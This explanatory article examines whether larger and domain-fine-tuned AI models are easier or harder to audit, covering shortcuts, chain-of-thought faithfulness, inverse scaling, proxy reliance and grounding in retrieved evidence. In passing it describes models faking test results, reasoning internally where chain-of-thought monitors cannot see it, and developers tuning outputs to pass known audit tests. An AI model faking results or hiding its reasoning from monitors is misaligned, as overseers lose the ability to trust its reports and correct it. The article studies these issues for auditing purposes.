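# Whether scale and domain fine-tuning make AI models easier or harder to audit

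## What it means for a model to be auditable

In an audit of an AI model, someone, usually from outside the company that built it, systematically checks how the model behaves and whether it meets stated requirements. A model is auditable to the extent that an outsider can determine, from evidence open to inspection, what its outputs depend on and how it will behave. Developers keep building larger models, and they and their customers keep adapting general models to fields such as medicine. Researchers disagree about whether these trends make models easier or harder to audit, partly because they measure different things.

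*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers the whole company, including its hardware, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. It separates evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. It also ranks audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest, which is not yet technically feasible, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Auditability here concerns the model alone, though an auditor's access to the model depends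 on the company.

### Three kinds of cue

A hypothetical hospital uses a model that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A cue is any property of the input that changes the model's output. This model could rely on cues of very different quality.

One feature the model might use is the shadow that an infection leaves on the lung image. A doctor can look at the same patch of lung, judge whether it looks infected, and accept it as a reason for the diagnosis.

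Another cue the model could use is the small marker that the hospital's technicians place at the edge of each image. If most of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from a single hospital, that hospital's marker predicts pneumonia. Anyone can see the marker, and any doctor would reject it as a reason for a diagnosis. It is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change, for instance when a hospital with different markers uses the model. Real medical imaging models have learned shortcuts like this.

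The model might also respond to a faint pattern in the brightness of thousands of pixels, too spread out for a person to see. Nobody can tell by looking at the image whether the pattern is a sign of disease that medicine has not yet described or an artifact of the scanner's software.

Only the shadow makes the diagnosis both right and checkable. An auditor can recognise the marker, but a diagnosis based on it is right only by coincidence. A diagnosis based on the invisible pattern may be right for years, yet a doctor can confirm it only by other tests or by waiting to see what happens to the patient. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need for a radiologist, who has to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of the pixels that mattered does not establish.

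Some cues are harder to classify. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult diagnosis task in which the patient's sex strongly influenced a model's answers, but the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it. Sex affects the odds of many diseases, so a doctor might accept it as a reason in one case and reject it in another. An auditor then needs to know how much the cue influenced the answer as well as whether it did.

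### What an auditor can examine

The most basic evidence is the model's behaviour on inputs that the auditor chooses. The auditor of the X-ray model could cover the marker with a grey square, run the image again and see whether the probability changes. This takes only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it lets the auditor try situations that have not yet come up in use. But the auditor has to think of the right test, and would cover the marker only after suspecting that it mattered. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to search, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the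 outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

An auditor can use the same access to test whether the answer depends on the evidence supplied, a property called grounding. Suppose the model receives a referral letter and an X-ray. The auditor replaces the X-ray with another patient's and keeps the letter. If the two X-rays plainly differ but the diagnosis stays the same, it came from the letter or from what the model memorised in training.

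Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which the auditor can read. If the reasoning mentions the marker, the auditor has found something quickly, but they learn little from the lack of a mention until someone establishes that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

The last thing an auditor can examine is the model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Examining it fully requires white-box access, which Casper and colleagues define as full access to the system, including its parameters, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. An auditor with that access could search for a unit inside the network that responds to the marker and switch it off. Partial access of this kind is called grey-box access. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which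 covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This might be the fastest way to audit the X-ray model, since a table of where the training images came from would lead the auditor straight to the hospital with the marker.

Models that act on the world leave further evidence. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists external actions and messages between AI agents alongside written reasoning and internal activity. It distinguishes auditing before release from monitoring during use and from investigation after an incident. Much recent research concerns monitoring, so it reports results in terms of monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs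 and other evidence. A monitor can do its job by catching a forbidden action, but an auditor usually needs to know why the model took it.

### Accuracy, predictability and safety

A model can be accurate without being auditable. If the X-ray model relied on the invisible pattern, it might outperform every radiologist in the hospital, but none of them could check its diagnoses. A paper checklist that gives one point for each of four symptoms is auditable because anyone can see how it reached its score, but it will often be wrong.

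A model can also be predictable without being auditable. Someone with an exact copy of the model can predict its output on any scan by running the copy, but still does not know what the output depends on. They therefore cannot say in advance what will happen when the hospital replaces its scanners.

Auditability is distinct from safety. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raised the possibility that models are getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, in which case outsiders would lose the means to confirm the improvement. Conversely, a coding model that writes "I will fake the test result" in its reasoning, and then fakes it, is unsafe but very easy to audit.

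### How developers train a model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them ("14B" means 14 billion). Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the outputs score better on some measure.

For a language model the first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. The text comes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The usual yardstick for this stage is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that in fact came next, its perplexity is

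(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, and domain fine-tuning uses material from one field or task, such as radiology reports. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model makes many attempts at problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the procedure doesn't require the reasoning that leads to it to be complete or readable.

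That reasoning is the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes before its answer. Writing more of it takes more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question.

### Why the effect of size is hard to isolate

Scale means the size of a model and of its training, counted in parameters, data or compute. These quantities often rise together but can have different effects. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* treats pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute as three separate things to scale. OpenAI's separate work on chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning text, supports this distinction. In two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), it found that controllability rose somewhat with model size, with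 a weaker effect among the largest models, and fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. This pattern is unsettled, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. A claim that "scaling" makes reasoning text more or less controllable is therefore unclear unless it specifies which quantity increased.

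Most of the difficulties arise in one experiment by an independent researcher. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open-weight models an arrangement of four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps, and asked them to write the new arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written step with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. If the final answer follows from the wrong arrangement, it depends on the written steps. In the Qwen3 family, the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement 16 to 18% of the time at 0.6B parameters and 97 to 100% of the time at 14B.

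The larger models were also much better at the task. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the planted error correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with the accuracy of the models' own unedited steps. A model that cannot keep track of the boxes cannot carry an error forward, so the small models' low rates partly reflect their poor performance on the task. Xin therefore recalculated the rate using only problems on which a model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, the rate still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). Without such a correction, a study that compares large and small models on one fixed test may be measuring how easy the test is for each model.

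Differences in training also confound comparisons between model sizes. In the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the larger models trained on more text, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of data. Every Qwen3 model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, which makes that family a cleaner comparison. Even there, training can change the result at a fixed size. On the corrected measure, the 1.7B base model followed the planted error 58% of the time, while its post-trained version followed it 86% of the time and was far more accurate on the task.

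Hardware limits can also distort comparisons between model sizes. The largest models did not fit in the memory of Xin's single graphics card, so Xin ran them in a compressed form. The same compression cut a 4B model's step accuracy from 96% to 88%. Since compression lowered accuracy, it cannot explain why accuracy rose with size, but in another study it could produce a difference unrelated to size.

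For these reasons, comparisons between models in the same family, which share a design and a training recipe, are more informative than comparisons across families. In Xin's data, for example, a 1.7B Qwen3 model and a 4B Gemma 3 model both followed the planted error 85% of the time, while an 8B Llama 3.1 model followed it 73% of the time. Ranking these three by parameter count would suggest that larger models are less auditable.

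Comparisons over time are even weaker evidence about the effect of size, though they may matter most to a working auditor. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models in the test reached about 6 minutes. An auditor can use these figures to judge what to expect of the newest model, but not to determine what produced the jump, because successive products can differ in design, data, reinforcement learning and size.

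### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect larger models to be easier to audit because they learn concepts closer to human ones. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an early version of this argument from Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled approximations. More powerful models can represent those concepts clearly. He gave the example of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with clearer internal concepts than the older, weaker AlexNet. There is a similar hope that models with better language and reasoning skills will be better at explaining why they gave an answer. Xin's result adds some support, at least on a task that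 requires many steps in order.

Greater ability could also make models harder to audit. A more capable model can do more of a problem internally, so less of its reasoning appears in the text. It can also pick up fainter patterns, like the invisible one in the X-rays. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a written chain of thought. From this and its results on controllability, the company concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up, though it called both measures imperfect proxies. AISI has tracked several properties that monitoring relies on in its tests of new models, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Orgad and colleagues report that some faults auditors look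 for, including biases and hallucinations (confident false statements), persist or even worsen as models grow.

Olah thought that models' internal concepts would get clearer until models reached roughly human ability, and would then stay crisp but become alien to people. Whether language models follow this predicted curve is disputed. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reproduces an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted the confused middle stretch, at least for language, because one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. The other party replied that the curve already allows for very simple models being easy to interpret. AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report on oversight, and Taylor and the other authors could not resolve some disagreements, including one over the extent and impact of non-human concepts.

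Both expectations can also hold at once, since a larger model may need written steps less on short problems but still need them on long ones. In Xin's experiment, when there were only two swaps to track, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. With four or more swaps, every capable model scored at chance without written steps. Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute problems suggest that the newest models can handle much longer problems before they need to write anything down.

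## Shortcuts and unrecognisable cues in larger models

A larger model usually scores higher than a smaller one on the same test, but the score does not show which cues the model used. To show how easily a network can learn a shortcut, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned position instead of shape, since both rules fit the training images equally well.

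### How to measure reliance on a shortcut

A standard test set is a random portion of the same data the developer used for training, so a cue that works in training also works in the test. To expose a shortcut, an auditor needs cases in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

Suppose that two models diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, and that the hospital's marker agrees with the true diagnosis in 95% of cases.

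| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the marker agrees with the diagnosis (95% of cases) | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy where the marker misleads (5% of cases) | 40% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| Overall accuracy if the marker misleads in half of all cases | 69% | 93% |

Model A's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. Among 1,000 patients, model B would get six more right than model A, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But the marker misleads for 50 of those patients, and model A would get 20 of them right while model B would get 45. At a hospital where the marker meant nothing, model A would fail about a third of the time.

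Some researchers using this test report the error rate in whichever group of cases a model handles worst, and others report how far accuracy falls when the cue stops working. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports this drop for models that answer questions about a text, using shortcuts such as picking an answer that sits close to words from the question. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 AI systems, measures separately whether a system can identify a cue and how far that cue moves its answer. A system might, for example, recognise that five reports all repeat one original source and still give them the weight of five independent ones.

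In all these tests, as in Xin's experiment on planted errors, a model that cannot do the task can look free of shortcuts because it has little accuracy to lose.

### Size and shortcuts in older models

Some of the best evidence that scale helps comes from image recognition. Many image models rely heavily on texture, which is enough to identify most objects in ordinary photographs. Researchers test for this with altered images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The usual measure is shape bias, which *FlexiViT* (2022) defines as

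shape bias = S / (S + T) × 100%,

where S is the number of images that the model classifies by shape and T is the number that it classifies by texture. People score 96%, while most image models score between 20 and 30%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a score of 87% for ViT-22B, then the largest model of its type.

This is a big step towards relying on shape, as people do, but size is not the only possible explanation. ViT-22B also trained on about 4 billion images, far more than many of the models in the comparison. The ratio can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. In *FlexiViT*'s tests, models that divided images into larger patches had a higher shape bias mainly because they had become worse at recognising texture.

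Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that larger networks can rely more on shortcuts. In one task, networks classified celebrities' hair as blond or not blond. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, so gender predicted hair colour. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally, and made the network wider. Average error fell as the network grew, but error on the worst group rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to more than 60% in networks large enough to fit every training example.

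Memorisation explains the difference. A small network cannot memorise the few blond men in the training set, and its mistakes on them carry extra weight in training, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. A large network can memorise those men and use gender for most other people. It then has a perfect training score but fails on blond men it has not seen before.

In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size caused this harm only when the shortcut worked in far more cases than it failed and was also clearer in the input than the real evidence. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did better on the worst group than any small model. When training did not give extra weight to rare groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

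Language models can pick up a shortcut from the examples in a prompt, with no further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models a few labelled reviews, adding an irrelevant word or sentence to those with one particular label. They then added the same text to test reviews whose correct label was different. On one set of film reviews, the added word cut the accuracy of OPT models by 6 percentage points at 1.3B parameters, 1 at 2.7B, 9 at 6.7B and 21 at 13B.

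Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results are uneven. On product reviews, an added sentence lowered the 13B OPT model's score by 35 points and the smaller OPT models' scores by between 49 and 59. They also compared two sizes of GPT-2, but the smaller one scored about 50% on film reviews before any change, which is no better than guessing.

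### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Inverse scaling means that a measured quality gets worse as models get larger. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find examples and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. Two of the winning tasks are shortcut tests like those Tang and colleagues used, with correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

The Hindsight Neglect task asks whether a person was right to take a bet. In every example in the prompt, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, but the final question breaks this pattern. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, takes the bet and wins. He was wrong to take it, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. Small models answered at random. Many larger ones did worse than random, because they had inferred from the examples that a bet was right if it won.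 GPT-4, the newest model in the comparison, performed well.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy rose throughout on the remaining one.

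Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They call this explanation speculative. The recovery was often incomplete, with the largest model still performing close to or below the level of the smallest. But a single worked example in the prompt ended the steady decline on the four remaining tasks.

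If the explanation is right, a shortcut does the most damage in a model that is just capable enough to find it. An auditor then cannot tell from small models whether larger ones will be more or less affected, and the capability level at which shortcuts do the most damage could differ with each new task.

### Longer reasoning in newer models

Developers now also scale the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes a model rely on better cues. One task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As the researchers allowed it more reasoning, its predictions shifted towards sleep and stress, which sound plausible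 but predict grades less well.

The shift largely disappeared when the prompt included 16 students with their actual grades. The effect also varied by model. Of the nine that Gema and colleagues tested, several had no clear trend and one, Qwen3-32B, improved with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning did little harm on the original Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which suggests that training scale and reasoning length bring out different faults.

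*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a more consistent effect. When prompts contained misleading material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark and model tested. That experiment compared the shorter and longer answers a model happened to give to the same question, so the extra length may partly result from confusion. Gema and colleagues also set reasoning budgets directly, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself does harm. An auditor who tests a model only at a low reasoning budget could miss a cue that it uses at a high one.

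### Predictive cues that people cannot recognise

A shortcut like the hospital marker is at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image models also learn from patterns people cannot see. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give a wrong answer.

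Their definition starts with two classes of image, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average, so that

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E means the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

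A non-robust feature predicts the right answer on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can make it predict the wrong one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether models can learn solely from patterns that people cannot see. They altered ordinary photographs slightly, until a standard model assigned each one to a different class, and then relabelled them to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images, which all seemed mislabelled to a person, and it achieved good accuracy on normal photographs with correct labels. The visible content of the training images could not have taught it to do this, so it must have learned from invisible patterns that also occur in real photographs.

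Later researchers have disputed what these non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them with four training methods, three of which do not use labels. Each method was scored by its accuracy relative to training on the original images. In the worst case, non-robust features scored 0.307 on a standard set of small photographs, against 0.791 for robust ones. The paper concludes that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one way of training than to real properties of objects. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, recognisable parts of objects, such as a dog's nose. An auditor who isolated such a cue might be able to make sense of it.

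*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features, which are predictive cues, from "adversarial bugs", which involve no predictive cues and exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters. So an auditor who fools a model with an invisible change has not yet shown that the model normally relies on an invisible cue.

### Whether image models look where people look

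Ilyas and colleagues showed that models can classify images correctly using cues people don't recognise, but not whether better models depend on them more. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) examined this question by comparing 84 image models with people. The human data came from online games in which players marked the parts of a picture that mattered most for recognising the object. For each model, the researchers mapped how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect its answer, then correlated this map with the human one. They scaled the results so that 100% is the agreement between two groups of people.

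The highest agreement with people was 38%, from DenseNet121. Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose, to 22% for the most accurate. People tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, while the models drew more on the surroundings. The comparison is limited because pixel maps are a rough guide to what a model uses. A single average map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture, agreed with people more than about half of the models did.

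The decline is also tied more clearly to accuracy than to size. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the analysis on hundreds of models and found that agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. Among the models past that point, neither parameter count nor any other design choice explained the differences in agreement.

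Other measures of likeness to people give mixed results:

- *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models and longer training both reduced agreement with people's judgements of distorted images.
- *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) tested basic abilities such as detecting faint contrast, and found no apparent relation between a model's complexity and its likeness to people.
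- *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared mistakes on distorted images, and found that people's errors resembled each other's more than they resembled those of almost any model.

A model can make more human-like mistakes while using different parts of the image than people do. ViT-22B had the most human-like errors and the highest shape bias on record in 2023, but it may still rely on cues that people wouldn't recognise. Shape bias measures which of two cues that people can name a model favours, and doesn't test for any others.

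Developers can reduce the gap by training for it. Fel and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a model's map differed from the human one. The resulting models agreed with people more than any other models they tested, and were more accurate than the same designs trained without the penalty. The method required a large collection of human judgements about where to look, which exists for everyday objects but would be expensive to gather for medical scans.

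### When a cue tracks a protected group

A patient's neighbourhood, like their sex, can be real evidence about health, but it may also correlate with race. Ignoring it may make a model less accurate, but relying on it too much will lead the model to treat racial groups differently for no good reason.

The usual audit changes a detail linked to a group, such as a name or a dialect, and checks whether the decision changes. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, criticise the common practice of using one such detail as if any other sign of the same group would give the same result. Even when the detail is well chosen, a changed decision could be a reasonable response to evidence.

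Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, address this by calculating how much the decision should change. They showed language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which should have priority. Some of the numbers describing each patient always predicted risk. Others, the proxies, varied with a hidden group that the prompt never mentioned, and the researchers controlled how much these predicted. They then replaced one patient's proxies with the values that the patient would have had in the other group. A model's reliance is

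P(picks the patient, proxies from group 1) − P(picks the patient, proxies from group 0),

averaged over all pairs and expressed in percentage points.

For comparison, Wu and Xiao tested the same replacements on a Bayesian linear regression, a simple statistical model that learned from the same 80 example patients the language model saw in its prompt. The regression's reliance on the proxies shows how much reliance those examples could support, so any additional reliance by a language model is unwarranted.

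In the first test, the proxies predicted nothing, and the regression's average reliance on them was zero. All four language models relied on them heavily, partly because of how the prompt displayed them. Reliance fell when Wu and Xiao replaced the numbers with four ordered levels, and fell further when they replaced the levels with arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information.

| Reliance on proxies that predict nothing (percentage points) | Numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
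|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Qwen3.7-max did not show the first drop, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference between levels and codes could be due to chance. Overall, the results suggest that the models treat a higher value as a sign of greater need, whether or not the examples support it.

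Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive. The regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, but the language models hardly adjusted. For each extra point of reliance the examples warranted, three of the models added an average of 0.05 points. GPT-5.6 Terra added 0.28 in a repeated measurement, still far below the full point warranted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless and 21 when about 23 was warranted. An ordinary audit would have recorded nearly the same result both times, although the model relied far too much on the proxies in the first case and about the right amount in the second.

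Accuracy did not reveal the problem either. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by about two points while their reliance differed by almost 17.

The method is harder to apply outside a simulation, because the auditor needs outcome data to estimate what each field predicts. Wu and Xiao tried it with real hospital records and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing patients' insurers and admission sources with values typical of the other racial group barely changed the model's choices. But when they switched a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, and built the outcome so that the switch justified a shift of about 10 points, the model shifted by 40.

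Wu and Xiao did not compare models of different sizes, but tests of ViT-22B offer some evidence about the effect of size. Its developers used it and smaller models to predict from photographs whether people were smiling, which varied with gender in the data. Size alone did not change the gap between how often men and women were predicted to be smiling, because an accurate model reproduces the pattern in its data. However, the largest model had a smaller gap in accuracy between the two groups.

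### Which shortcuts disappear with scale

Scale helps most when a model uses a poor cue because it cannot yet do the real task. The recovery on Hindsight Neglect fits this description, and the shift from texture to shape may too. Such shortcuts should keep disappearing as models improve, although harder tasks will bring new ones.

A shortcut that predicts the answer in the training data is more persistent, since training rewards its use. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simple class of models that relying on such a cue can reduce error on data like the training data. More data of the same kind does not remove the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows usually stand on grass, so a billion photographs will link cows to grass just as a small collection does. Changing the mix of data did help in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. When they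 balanced the groups by discarding most of the common cases, large networks did well even on the group they handled worst, with less than 5% of the data.

Scale does not bring a model's cues closer to ones that people recognise, at least in image models above a certain accuracy. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of unrecognisable cues if they predict well.

An outside auditor may also be unable to trace a shortcut to its source. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and perform worse when a familiar structure appears with an unfamiliar topic. GPT-4o and Llama 4 showed a similar drop, but the researchers could not confirm that the same shortcut caused it, because they did not know whether those models had been trained on the dataset containing the shortcut.

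## Whether larger models answer from the evidence they are given

A shortcut can be anywhere in a model's input, but many products tell the model which evidence to use. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages, and the model answers from them and cites them so that a person can check the answer. This check is useful only if the model based its answer on those passages.

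### Agreement, dependence and citation

Researchers use "grounded" and "faithful" for three properties: the answer agrees with the source, the source caused the answer, and the citation identifies the passage the model used.

Agreement between an answer and its source is the easiest to test, because a person or another model can compare the two. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a true statement can still lack support in the document the answer was meant to be based on, so agreement is different from truth.

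To test whether the document caused the answer, an auditor has to run an experiment. The auditor can change a fact in the document and see whether the answer changes to match, or remove the document and see whether the answer stays the same. For a question about an image, the auditor removes the image, which matters for medical models that can answer without using the scan. Changing a fact and removing the document can give different results. If a model has memorised a fact that is also in the document, removing the document won't change the answer, but altering the fact in the document may still change the answer to match.

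*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have received the cited passage, the passage must support the statement, and the passage must have had a causal effect on the statement. A model can meet the first two by answering from memory and then citing a passage that happens to match, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

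Suppose a document gives the year of the first Moon landing as 1968. A user asks for the year, and the model answers 1969 from memory and cites the document. The answer is right, but an auditor who follows the citation finds a different date and cannot tell where 1969 came from. The most useful answer would report the document's date and add that it is wrong. If the document had been correct, the answer and citation would have looked right even if the model had ignored the document. The model also cannot rely on memory when the document is newer than its training data or describes a patient it has never encountered.

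### Memory against the document

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, ran an early version of the swap test. They took questions with passages that contained the answer, and replaced the answer with another name or number of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

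M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is how often the model gave the original answer and p_s is how often it gave the substitute from the altered passage. The ratio leaves out answers that matched neither, which were common.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of T5, a language model from Google, on real search questions. On questions from the training data, the ratio rose from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It was much lower for questions whose answers had not appeared in training, but it also rose with size. When the researchers added passages with swapped facts to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

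Larger models may be less likely to follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training because they have memorised more facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that all five models it tested followed a contradicting document less often when the fact was well known. A Llama model followed the document 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 54% for those it was most certain of. These results are for prompts that drew on the model's own knowledge, for instance by having it answer before it saw the document.

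Conversely, *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflicting document lowered performance even on tasks where the model was supposed to ignore it and answer from memory.

### Contextual entrainment

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this pull changes with size. They studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word simply because it has appeared in the prompt. For a token t, it is

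Δ = logit(t, with the added text) − logit(t, without it),

where the logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

The researchers gave models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", each preceded by one of four kinds of text: a false statement (that the capital is Munich), a related truth (that the capital of France is Paris), an irrelevant truth (that dolphins are mammals) or a random word ("Telescope"). They then measured how much the text raised the score of the wrong word it contained.

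They fitted the results to a power law, E(N) = a × N^b, where E is the boost to the wrong word and N is the number of parameters. If b is negative, the boost shrinks as models grow. With b = −0.33, a model ten times larger has about half the boost, since 10^−0.33 ≈ 0.47.

| Text before the sentence (Cerebras-GPT models) | Exponent b | Boost at 111M | Boost at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
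| Related truth | −0.14 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant truth | +0.09 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that the largest models resist false statements four times better than the smallest but are twice as prone to copy arbitrary words. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same trends, but the changes were smaller. Between 410M and 12B parameters, the boost from false statements fell by a factor of 2.4 and the boost from random words rose by a factor of 1.7.

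The finding about random words is less serious than it sounds, because the correct answer's score also rose with size. Its average lead over the random word grew from 5.5 points in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111M) to 8.2 in the largest (13B), so the largest model was further from answering "Telescope". False statements made a bigger practical difference. When given a false statement, the smallest model scored the false answer 5.5 points above the true one, while the largest scored the true answer 1.0 point above the false one. The largest model was more accurate, but, as in the Moon example, its answer depended less on the supplied text.

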